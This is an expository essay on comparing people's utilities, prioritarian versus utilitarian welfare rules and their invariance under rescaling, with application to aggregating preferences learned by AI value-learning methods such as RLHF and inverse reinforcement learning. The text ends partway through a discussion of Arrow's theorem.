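# Comparing people's utilities and giving priority to the worse off in AI value learning

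## Utility numbers, well-being and priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Its main rival, utilitarianism, holds that a gain of a given size matters equally whoever receives it. Both views rank outcomes by calculating with numbers that represent how well each person's life goes, so the numbers must mean the same thing for everyone. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, trace the philosophical debate to a lecture Derek Parfit gave in 1991, and add that welfare economists had worked with the same idea, under other names, since the 1970s.

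The debate now has a practical side in artificial intelligence. In value learning, engineers infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback and give an AI system the result as its objective. This yields a utility function for each person, which assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. The zero and the unit of those numbers are arbitrary. An engineer who wanted the system to favour the worse off would have to work out from these numbers who is worse off, and by how much. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is possible.

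### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 0 and −8 (figures from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*). Such a utility function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers carries information. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists argued that people's choices could never reveal more than this order, and that economics should stop treating utility as a quantity.

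Ordinal utilities are no use for decisions under risk, because their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and another offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now ranks above the first.

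Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between gambles reveal more than choices between sure things, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok must be at ¾, since ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. The method also works for options outside that range. If she is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and an even chance of Delhi or Amsterdam, Delhi must be at 2. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. They are cardinal, meaning that the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful, as well as their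 order.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4, plus 1. In general, if the expected value of u represents a person's preferences between gambles, so does the expected value of au + b, for any b and any a greater than 0, and no other kind of change to u works. Mathematicians call the change from u to au + b a positive affine transformation. It keeps gambles in the same order because the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b.

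Temperature scales behave in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 20 °C to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18 degrees, again two to one. With length, even ratios of the measurements themselves are the same in every unit, because zero length is not set by convention. A pencil half as long as a ruler in centimetres is also half as long in inches. Ratios of utility would be meaningful in this way only if some option had a privileged claim to the number zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out.

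Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person has a vNM utility function exactly when her preferences meet four conditions, and not everyone's do. She can rank any two lotteries (completeness). If she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C (transitivity). For any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one (continuity). And if she likes A at least as much as B, she likes a lottery with A as a prize at least as much as the same lottery with B in A's place (independence).

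Real people break the last condition, as in a well-known case that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no single set of utilities fits both preferences. A machine that fits vNM utilities to such a person can at best approximate their preferences.

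### Three kinds of comparison between people

A second traveller might make exactly the same choices between lotteries as the first. The numbers 0, ¾ and 1 would then represent both of them, but it does not follow that Cardiff is worth as much to one as to the other. The three cities may range from torment to bliss for one traveller, and only from bad to slightly less bad for the other. The decision-theory entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with much the same case, and adds that even complete agreement over every possible lottery would not remove the difficulty.

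List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes three kinds of claim about such a pair. A comparison of levels states that i is at least as well off in x as j is in y, or uᵢ(x) ≥ uⱼ(y). A comparison of gains, which List calls a comparison of units, states the ratio between a change for one person and a change for another, for instance that a move from y to x does three times as much for i as for j. A comparison with a zero states whether a person is above, on or below some significant line, such as the line between pleasure and pain. It mentions only one person but still compares people, because it sorts them by where they fall relative to the line.

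List counts such a statement as meaningful only if it stays true under every rewriting of the numbers that the measurement allows. Preferences between gambles let each person's numbers be rewritten with a separate a and b, so all three kinds of statement fail. For example, multiplying the other traveller's numbers by 100 and subtracting 50 doesn't change her choices between lotteries, but it moves her cities to −50, 25 and 50. She is now far below her companion in Amsterdam, where they were level. Her gain from going on to Cardiff, which equalled her companion's, is now a hundred times as large. Her number for Amsterdam has also changed from zero to a negative number.

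Linking people's utility scales restores some of the comparisons. If everyone shares a unit but each person's zero is set separately, we can compare gains but not levels. If everyone's utilities can only be multiplied by the same a and shifted by the same b, we can compare both levels and gains, but the scale has no meaningful zero. If each person has a fixed zero but a separate unit, we can tell who is above or below zero, but little else.

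### Utility as a record of preference

List has in mind a utility that is a form of welfare a person experiences. vNM utility by itself represents only what someone prefers, and people have preferences for reasons other than their own good. A woman may want a rainforest she will never visit to survive, and give money to save it. A man may prefer a glass without knowing that it contains poison. The rainforest and the glass get high utility numbers, but those numbers don't measure how well either person's life goes. Some economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, while most philosophers treat it as a judgment that one option is more desirable than another. Neither is the same as well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for that person.

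Even when a person is well informed and cares only about herself, her choices between gambles don't settle how much good each outcome would do her. The traveller was indifferent between Bangkok and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff. She would make the same choice whether Bangkok would do her three quarters as much good as Cardiff, measured from Amsterdam, or only half as much, with a dislike of risk that makes her demand a three-in-four chance before she gives up a sure thing. Ruling out the second explanation requires Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that one prospect is better for a person exactly when it gives her more expected well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes this claim as widely adopted but open to rejection. Much of the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians depends on it.

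### The utilitarian sum and the prioritarian sum

Utilitarians and prioritarians both start from well-being numbers. Write wᵢ(x) for the well-being of person i in outcome x. The utilitarian score of x is

w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + w_N(x)

and the prioritarian score is

g(w₁(x)) + g(w₂(x)) + … + g(w_N(x)),

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. "Strictly increasing" means that more well-being always raises the score. "Strictly concave" means that the curve of g bends over, so that each further unit of well-being adds less than the one before it. The square root is an example. Going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, going from 1 to 2 adds about 0.41, and going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05. In this definition the w's already carry comparisons between people, both of levels and of differences. Prioritarians assume at the outset what preferences between gambles fail to provide.

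Parfit introduced the view with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family with one healthy child and one sick child must choose between the city, where the sick child can get treatment, and a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit put the healthy child at 20 and the sick child at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The totals are 30 and 34, so a utilitarian chooses the suburb. A prioritarian could choose either, depending on g. With g(w) = √w, the suburb is still better, scoring 8 against 7.63. With the more sharply curved g(w) = −1/w, the city is narrowly better, scoring −0.150 against −0.151. Prioritarianism is therefore a family of rankings, one for each g. Adler and Norheim describe this family as running from something close to utilitarianism, where g is nearly linear, to something close to absolute priority for the worst off.

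Prioritarians give people priority according to their absolute level of well-being, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high up a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. An egalitarian in Parfit's sense thinks inequality is bad in itself, and so must accept that if the better off lose their advantage and nobody gains, the result is better in at least one way. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians avoid it because, on their view, a loss of well-being is never an improvement in any respect. But their view requires utility numbers that represent absolute levels of well-being.

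### Three axioms

The prioritarian sum has several rivals, and three axioms are enough to exclude them all. The axioms apply to rankings that economists call welfarist. On these rankings, two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both, and one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Swapping people's positions makes no moral difference.

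The Pigou–Dalton axiom requires that a pure transfer, in which a worse-off person gains exactly what a better-off person loses and the gap between them shrinks, be an improvement. For example, if four people have well-being levels (10, 2, 25, 5), moving 3 units from the person at 10 to the person at 2 gives (7, 5, 25, 5), which is better according to the axiom. A utilitarian is indifferent, since the total is 42 both times. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar and leading defender of prioritarianism, argues for the axiom by treating each person as having a claim to the outcome that is better for them. Both people in a pure transfer have equally much at stake, so if a person's level affects the strength of their claim, it can only favour the one who is worse off. The utilitarian has to reply that a person's level does not affect the strength of their claim.

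Under Separability, people unaffected by a choice have no influence on which option is better. If (5, 5, 5, 5) is better than (10, 3, 5, 5), for example, then (5, 5, 80, 30) must be better than (10, 3, 80, 30), because the last two people are unaffected in both cases. This excludes rules that weight people by rank. Suppose such a rule multiplies the lowest number by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, and the choice is between Able at 50 with Baker at 100, and Able at 54 with Baker at 90. If a bystander, Rick, is at 70 either way, the options score 390 and 392, so the rule favors the more equal one. If Rick is at 10, they score 230 and 228, so it favors the less equal one. Rick's level would affect the ranking even if he lived on Mars or had died in ancient Egypt. Parfit had objected to average utilitarianism on similar grounds, because it makes Egyptology relevant to the decision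 whether to have children.

Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after any sufficiently small change in people's well-being. (The vNM condition of the same name is different and concerns one person's lotteries.) Continuity rules out leximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person in each is, with the next-worst-off compared only to break a tie. Under leximin, the worst-off person should get a pill that would keep his headaches from growing slightly more severe, even if the pill could instead cure a thousand people, each barely better off than he is, of a serious chronic illness.

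Any welfarist ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton, Separability and Continuity is prioritarian for some g. This is a strong result, but applying it to learned utilities requires two kinds of comparison between people. Pigou–Dalton, the axiom that separates prioritarians from utilitarians, applies only where we can recognise a pure transfer. To do that, we must know that one person is worse off than another, which is a comparison of levels, and that a loss to one equals a gain to the other, which is a comparison of gains.

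### Ann and Ben

A two-person example illustrates the disagreement. Option X gives Ann 0 and Ben 9, while option Y gives each of them 4.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

X is better by the plain sum, 9 to 8, but Y is better by the sum of square roots, 4 to 3. Moving from X to Y takes 5 from Ben and gives only 4 to Ann, so it is not a pure transfer, and Pigou–Dalton does not rank them. The ranking depends on how sharply g bends. Consider the rules that raise each number to the same power between 0 and 1 and add up the results. All of them are prioritarian, but they put Y first when the power is below about 0.85 and X first when it is above that.

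These verdicts depend on the 9 and the 4s measuring well-being on one common scale. If they are vNM utilities, 0.9 and 0.4 would fit Ben's choices between gambles just as well as 9 and 4, and with those figures even the plain sum is higher for Y.

### How an AI system comes by such numbers

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which scores what happens, and the system works out behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The system starts with a record of what Ann did in various situations and assumes that she was acting well, or fairly well, by some reward function that nobody has written down. It then searches for a function under which her recorded actions score at least as high as the alternatives open to her. For example, if she keeps taking the longer road home along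 the river, a reward for the view explains her route better than a reward for speed alone. The system can then use the inferred function to plan in situations where nobody has observed her. Usually more than one function fits the record, so the result also depends on what the programmers assume.

It can also ask for her judgment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to adjust a language model after its initial training on text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Annotators look at a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, a function that gives every response y a score r(y). They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks y over z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Equal scores mean an even chance,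 a lead of 1 means 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 50 to every score would change no prediction, and the zero is as arbitrary here as it was for the traveller. Finally, the engineers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they began with.

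With a single user, this would be enough. But Ann is better off with Y and Ben with X, and a system that serves both can carry out only one. It needs a rule for turning two sets of preferences into one decision, and engineers who never discuss the rule still end up using one. Standard RLHF pools the comparisons from all annotators and fits one reward model to them. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, this amounts to the Borda rule from voting theory, which ranks responses by how likely a randomly chosen annotator is to prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. If X and Y are the only candidates, and Ann always marks Y while Ben always marks X, the two options get the same score. The scores don't depend on how much Ben gains from X or on the fact that X leaves Ann with nothing.

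A designer who wants such facts to count can learn a separate reward function for each person and then combine them with a sum, a sum of square roots or some other formula. Combining a 9 from Ben's function with a 0 from Ann's in this way treats the two numbers as if they were on the same scale. But each function was learned from one person's choices alone and has its own zero and unit, so comparing Ann's numbers with Ben's needs a further justification.

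## Which welfare rules survive a change of scale

Formulas for combining Ann's and Ben's numbers rely on different features of them. The plain sum relies on the sizes of people's gains and losses, and the sum of square roots also relies on how far each person is above zero. Economists check whether a formula relies on more than the numbers can support by rewriting the numbers on an equally good scale and seeing whether the ranking of outcomes changes. The requirement that the ranking not change is called invariance. Philosophers dispute whether this is a fair demand on a moral ranking, but most economists who work on welfare rules accept it.

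### Five kinds of scale

Which scales count as equally good depends on which comparisons between people the numbers are meant to represent. As before, a new number is a times the old one plus b, so a changes the unit and b moves the zero. The assumptions below differ in whether everyone must use the same a and the same b. For each assumption, the last column gives a statement that it makes meaningful in the example where X gives Ann 0 and Ben 9, and Y gives each of them 4.

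| Scale | Permitted rewriting of uᵢ | Example of a meaningful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scales | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Ann prefers Y and Ben prefers X |
| Common unit | auᵢ + bᵢ | Ben would lose more than Ann would gain by a move from X to Y |
| Common scale | auᵢ + b | Ann is worse off than Ben in X |
| Fixed zero | auᵢ | Ben is 2¼ times as well off in X as in Y |
| Fixed unit | uᵢ + b | Ben is 9 units better off than Ann in X |

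Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call the common unit "cardinal unit comparability" and the common scale "cardinal full comparability". The fewer rewritings a scale permits, the more information it carries and the more rules pass the test. If it permitted none, every rule would pass, but only one number could correctly represent how well off Ann is. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, finds that absurd because well-being has no natural unit.

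The mathematics does not determine which row describes a given set of numbers. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that someone must first choose comparable utility functions for everybody, and thoroughly rational people can disagree about the choice. Utilities that a machine learns from each person's choices alone start in the top row.

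### Ann and Ben on new scales

Even the plain sum fails on separate scales, as we saw when we rescaled Ben's numbers. Doubling only Ann's numbers has the same effect. X led 9 to 8, but now Y leads 12 to 9. Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen proved that, under a few mild conditions, only dictatorial rules survive on separate scales.

Now suppose Ann's and Ben's utilities share a unit but not a zero, so we can add 10 to Ann's numbers alone. With Ann's number first, X becomes (10, 9) and Y becomes (14, 4). The sum still favours X, 19 to 18, because both totals have risen by 10. Leximin switches from Y to X, because the lowest number in X has risen from 0 to 9 while the lowest in Y is still 4. A rank-weighted rule that multiplies the lower number by 2 and the higher by 1 also switches, from favouring Y by 12 to 9 to favouring X by 28 to 22. Both rules depend on who is worse off in each outcome, and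 moving Ann's zero has made Ben the worse-off person in X instead of Ann.

On a common scale any shift applies to both people, so this cannot happen. Adding 20 to every number turns X into (20, 29) and Y into (24, 24). Leximin still favours Y, and so does the rank-weighted rule, 72 to 69. But the sum of square roots, which favoured Y by 4 to 3, now favours X by 9.857 to 9.798. The square-root curve is steep near zero, so Ann's gain of 4 counted for a lot before the shift. Between 20 and 29 the curve is almost straight, so Ben's larger loss outweighs her gain. The Nash product, which multiplies people's numbers, favoured Y by 16 to 0 and now favours X by 580 to 576.

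A fixed zero rules out such shifts and leaves only changes of unit. Multiplying everyone's numbers by 4 doubles every square root, so the order of the totals stays the same. The Nash product gives the same ranking even if each person's unit changes by a different factor. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that multiplying one person's utility by a constant in every outcome multiplies every product by that constant, so no judgment changes. If we measure each person's utility from an agreed outcome, such as the status quo, shifts cancel out too, and the ranking stays the same even when each person's utility is on a separate scale. This is the rule's main attraction for people who reject comparisons altogether.

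Another prioritarian rule adds up −e^(−cw) for each person, where c is a positive constant. Economists call these exponential rules the Kolm–Pollak family. With c = 0.1, X scores −1.407 and Y scores −1.341, so Y comes first. Adding 20 to everyone's numbers multiplies every term by the same factor, e^(−2), so the ranking stays the same. But changing the unit can change the ranking. If we divide all the numbers by 10, X scores −1.914 and Y scores −1.922, so X comes first.

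The table shows which rules always keep their ranking on each scale. The entries for powers, logarithms and the Nash product assume positive numbers, though the square root also works at zero.

| Rule | Separate scales | Common unit | Common scale | Fixed zero | Fixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sum of square roots | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Isoelastic (powers and logarithm) | no | no | no | yes | no |
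| Exponential (Kolm–Pollak) | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Nash product of the numbers as they stand | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Rank-weighted (generalised Gini) | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leximin | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

### Why a common scale excludes the prioritarian sum

None of the strictly concave sums in the table survives on a common scale, and neither would a strictly concave sum with any other g. An example from Roberts (2006), *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, shows why. Suppose a rule counts (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 gives (10, 10) and (9, 12). Doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 gives (10, 10) and (6, 18). A rule that survives on a common scale must therefore count all four distributions as equally good. Rank weights of 2 and 1 do so, giving each distribution a score of 30.

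A prioritarian cannot agree. If (10, 10) and (8, 14) are equally good, then one person's loss of 2 exactly offsets the other's gain of 4. Halving both changes gives (9, 12), which is better than (10, 10). Because g gets steeper further down, losing the first unit matters less than half as much as losing both, and because g flattens further up, gaining the first two units matters more than half as much as gaining all four. Doubling the changes instead gives (6, 18), which is worse than (10, 10) for the same reasons. Prioritarians become less willing to accept an unequal trade as it gets larger, but a common scale does not determine how large a trade is.

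Roberts points out that if we know only who is better off than whom, and how people's gains compare, we can't tell whether a society is in abject poverty or has unlimited riches. Prioritarians need to know this because the weight they give people depends on how well off they are in absolute terms.

We can also work out exactly which functions g survive each kind of change. Suppose everyone's well-being rises by b. The new totals of g(w + b) must rank outcomes just as the old totals of g(w) did. Whenever one person's gain in g exactly offset another's loss, it must still do so after the shift. Equal steps in g(w) must therefore become equal steps in g(w + b), which means that a graph of one against the other is a straight line:

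g(w + b) = α(b)g(w) + β(b),

where α(b) and β(b) depend on the shift but not on w. Assume for simplicity that g is smooth, and write g′(w) for its slope, the weight that a small gain receives at level w. Differentiating with respect to w gives g′(w + b) = α(b)g′(w), and setting w = 0 gives α(b) = g′(b)/g′(0). If s(w) is the weight at level w divided by the weight at level zero, then

s(w + b) = s(w)s(b).

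The only continuous functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, s(w) = e^(kw). If k is zero, every level gets the same weight, g is linear, and the rule is the utilitarian sum. If k is negative, the weight falls as people become better off, and the rule belongs to the Kolm–Pollak family. Blackorby and colleagues write the exponential solution with a positive exponent, which would favour the better off, but a negative exponent also solves the equation.

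The argument for a change of unit runs in parallel. For positive well-being, the condition is

g(aw) = α(a)g(w) + β(a).

Let r(w) be the weight at level w divided by the weight at level 1. The same steps now give r(aw) = r(a)r(w), and the continuous solutions are powers, r(w) = w^(−γ). Integrating gives

g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or g(w) = log w when γ = 1.

This is the isoelastic family, also called the Atkinson family after Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on measuring inequality. It is the plain sum of utilities when γ = 0 and twice the sum of their square roots when γ = ½. A higher γ gives more priority to the worse off.

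In the isoelastic family, the relative weight of two people depends on the ratio between their levels. With γ = 1, someone at 20 gets half the weight of someone at 10, and someone at 200 gets half the weight of someone at 100. In the Kolm–Pollak family, it depends on the difference between their levels. With c = 0.1, someone 10 units better off than another person gets about 37 per cent of that person's weight, whether the two are at 10 and 20 or at 100 and 110. A weight can follow both patterns only if it is the same at every level. A strictly concave g therefore needs either a zero or a unit with a special status, and a common scale has neither.

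Blackorby and colleagues go further, proving that the sum of g(w) is invariant only if every permitted rewriting leaves the numbers g(w) on a common unit. With square roots, comparisons between people would have to preserve differences in √w rather than in w. They find it difficult to justify such a scale unless g is linear, and count this as an important advantage of utilitarianism. But a fixed zero also meets their condition, since multiplying w by 4 multiplies √w by 2. So a prioritarian who can defend a fixed zero needn't claim anything special about square roots.

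Matthew Adler takes this route. According to Nebel, he thinks that ratios of well-being are meaningful and favours the Atkinson family because it is the only prioritarian one whose rankings stay the same when the unit changes. The same family appears in work on AI. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) defines an agent as aligned if it always maximises expected social welfare over time, with future welfare discounted. It calculates welfare in each state of society as a power mean, which raises everyone's utility to the power q, takes the average, and then takes the q-th root. For a q below 1, this ranks states in the same order as an isoelastic rule with γ = 1 − q. Designers who set q to ½ are therefore assuming a fixed zero, even if their utility scale doesn't have one. The paper treats the choice of scale as a philosophical question outside its scope.

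### Theorems without a formula

The derivation assumed that the rule adds up some function of each person's well-being. Several theorems give similar results without assuming any formula. They apply to rankings that are defined for every possible list of utilities and depend only on those utilities.

Suppose first that each person's utility scale has its own zero. Then the sum of utilities gives the only ranking that treats everyone alike, counts any change that benefits everybody as an improvement, and stays the same when each person's zero moves separately. This is a 1977 theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers, in the stronger form that Blackorby and colleagues prove.

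A two-person example with the distributions (8, 0) and (4, 4) illustrates the proof. Moving the first person's zero to subtract 4 from their utility in both distributions gives (4, 0) and (0, 4). These differ only in who gets what, so an impartial rule must rank them equally. The shift cannot change the ranking, so the rule must also rank (8, 0) and (4, 4) equally. But Pigou–Dalton ranks (4, 4) higher, because it can be reached from (8, 0) by a pure transfer to the worse-off person. An impartial rule therefore cannot satisfy Pigou–Dalton without comparisons of levels.

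The opposite kind of scale lets us compare people's utility levels but not their gains. Roberts reports that a rule that treats people alike must then rank outcomes by the utility of whoever is in one fixed position, such as the worst off or the third from the top. If the rule must also give lower positions at least as much weight as higher ones, that position must be the lowest.

On a common scale, which allows both kinds of comparison, the sum is again the only rule that survives under stronger conditions. Blackorby and colleagues credit this theorem to Eric Maskin and to Deschamps and Gevers, both in 1978. It requires at least three people. The ranking must treat people alike, count any change that is better for someone and worse for nobody as an improvement, satisfy Separability and Continuity, and stay the same when everyone's unit and zero change in the same way.

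Deschamps and Gevers also showed that without Continuity, only three kinds of ranking remain: leximin; its mirror image, leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best off; and rankings that always put the higher total first but may break ties in other ways. A weak equity condition excludes leximax. It requires only one case in which bringing two people's utilities closer together, with some loss to the better-off person, does not make things worse.

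These results leave very little room for moderate priority. A rule that ranks outcomes by total utility and breaks ties by leximin satisfies Pigou–Dalton, because a pure transfer leaves the total unchanged and leximin then decides. But if the totals differ by even a millionth, this rule gives the worse off no extra weight, whereas leximin alone gives them absolute priority. Anything in between requires a richer scale or giving up Separability.

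### Well-being below zero

The richer scale that Adler prefers has a fixed zero, and isoelastic rules can fail when someone falls below it. Population ethicists usually place the zero at a neutral life, neither worth living nor worth not living. A life of unrelieved suffering would then have negative well-being. Negative numbers have no real square roots, so one such life would make the sum of square roots undefined, and the rule could not rank anything.

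Other members of the family are defined for negative welfare but rank outcomes wrongly. Nebel mentions γ = 3, for which g(w) = −1/(2w²). Lowering someone's welfare from −1 to −2 raises their term from −0.5 to −0.125, so the rule favours making people with negative welfare worse off. He also mentions γ = ⅔, for which g(w) is three times the cube root of w. Suppose two people are at −8 and −1, so their cube roots add up to −3. If the worse-off person loses 1 and the other gains 1, they end up at −9 and 0, and the sum of their cube roots rises to −2.08, so the rule ranks the change as an improvement.

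Campbell Brown showed in 2007 that no prioritarian rule can cover both positive and negative well-being and survive every change of unit. Nebel gives a short proof. Four people start at zero. By Continuity, some loss to one person exactly offsets a gain of 1 to another. If that loss is 0.8, for example, then (1, −0.8, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Doubling the numbers must preserve this, so (2, −1.6, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).

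Moving 1 from the first person to the third now gives (1, −1.6, 1, 0), and then moving 0.8 from the fourth to the second gives (1, −0.8, 1, −0.8). Both are pure transfers, and so improvements by Pigou–Dalton, which makes the result better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But we can also reach the same result from (0, 0, 0, 0) by making the original neutral trade twice, once between the first two people and once between the last two. By Separability, the second trade is as neutral as the first, so the result is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which is a contradiction.

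One response is to put the zero at the worst possible life, so that nobody can fall below it. Nebel doubts that there is such a life, because any bad life could have contained more suffering. He also considers resetting the zero in each decision to the lowest level anyone has in any available option. Between X and Y, that level is Ann's 0 in X, and the sum of square roots favours Y. If we add an option Z that leaves both people at −20, resetting the zero adds 20 to every number, and the rule again switches from Y to X. Nebel uses a similar example to argue that resetting is absurd, because adding an option that is terrible for everyone can reverse the choice between the other two.

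Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid negative numbers by assuming that everyone reports utilities between a positive minimum and some maximum. But the choice of minimum then fixes where zero lies on the scale, which can change how the options rank. If the reports run from 1 to 10, Ann and Ben's options become X = (1, 10) and Y = (5, 5), and the sum of square roots is higher for Y, 4.47 to 4.16. Adding 20 to every report changes nothing about Ann or Ben, but the options become X = (21, 30) and Y = (25, 25), and the sum is higher for X, 10.06 to 10.

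A rule can cover both positive and negative numbers and still give some priority to the worse off if we don't require g to be strictly concave. Blackorby and colleagues describe a rule that counts positive numbers at face value and multiplies negative ones by a constant greater than 1. If the constant is 2, lifting someone from −5 to −4 counts for twice as much as lifting someone from 4 to 5. Changing the unit doesn't change the rule's rankings, but between two people who are both below zero, or both above it, the worse-off one gets no extra weight. The Kolm–Pollak family gives strict priority at every level, positive or negative, but a figure such as c = 0.1 means nothing until we know what one unit of well-being is.

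### Weighting people by rank

Rank-weighted rules need no special zero or unit. Replacing everyone's utility u with au + b, where a > 0, leaves the order of people from worst off to best off unchanged. Every outcome's score is multiplied by a and then increased by b times the sum of the weights, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list only the sum, the minimum and the maximum for a common scale, but rank-weighted rules belong on that list too unless we also require Separability.

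The generalised Gini family, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, uses positive weights that shrink with each step up the ranking from worst off to best off. Blackorby and colleagues describe a subfamily with one adjustable parameter, which moves the rule from the plain sum of utilities towards maximin, where the result depends only on the worst-off person. Weights of 5, 3 and 1 for three people lie in between, and rank outcomes in the way that corresponds to the Gini index of inequality. So a common scale is enough to give the worse off extra weight of any strength, provided the weight depends on a person's rank rather than their level of utility.

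Philosophers have usually classed these rules as egalitarian, since they compare people with one another. Lara Buchak rejects this reading and calls her own view relative prioritarianism. She agrees with prioritarians that inequality isn't bad in itself, and that how good a life is for someone depends only on that life. But she thinks the lives of the relatively worse off count for more in how well things go for the group.

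Buchak compares this to the strength of a chain, which we might take to be the average strength of the links or the strength of the weakest link. People who choose the weakest link think it counts for more in determining the strength of the whole, not that differences between links are bad in themselves. Consider three people with utilities of 100, 200 and 300, and weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Their weighted average is about 156. If everyone had 200, it would be 200, so the equal distribution is better even though no term in the calculation measures inequality. The view also doesn't approve of levelling down, because with positive weights any loss that benefits nobody lowers the score.

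Relative priority violates Separability, as in the case of Rick, the bystander whose level decided the choice between Able and Baker. Prioritarians see this as a decisive objection, because Rick has nothing at stake. A defender of relative priority can reply that Rick's level affects how much Able's and Baker's lives contribute to the good of the group, even though it affects neither life. This is easier to accept if the three of them belong to one household than if Rick lives on Mars, so the defender has to explain who belongs to the group. Someone who built rank weights into an AI system would also have to decide who belongs, and then estimate the well-being of everyone in the group, including people whom the system's decisions never affect.

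## The view that different people's utilities cannot be compared

Applying any rule that favours the worse off requires identifying them, but many economists hold that no facts about Ann and Ben could show which of them is worse off. The British economist Lionel Robbins gave the classic argument in 1932. Neither Ann nor Ben can measure what goes on in the other's mind by examining their own. If two observers disagree about whether Ann or Ben gets more satisfaction from a meal, no further study of Ann's and Ben's choices would show that either observer is wrong. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are value judgments rather than findings.

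Robbins did not conclude that people should stop comparing utilities. According to an article in Mises Wire, Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard held the stricter view that such comparisons are unscientific and have no place in welfare economics, but Robbins did not. Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, called the practical implications of his differences with a critic "very slender". Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, adds that Robbins still gave normative analysis an important role in economics. In Robbins's view, a government may tax Ben to feed Ann, provided it admits that the judgment behind the tax is ethical.

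The argument applies especially to systems that learn from behaviour. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling a reward function leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, so the two functions cannot be distinguished by observing that behaviour. Any scale for comparing Ann's utilities with Ben's would therefore come from the engineers, not the data.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

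Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) formally assumes that different people's utilities cannot be compared. Arrow assumed that utility cannot be measured in any way that matters for welfare, so a ranking of the options fully describes a person's tastes. He then asked whether any procedure could combine everyone's rankings into one social ranking. Majority voting sometimes fails to produce one. Suppose one voter ranks disarmament first, then cold war, then hot war. A second ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament, and a third ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Majorities then prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

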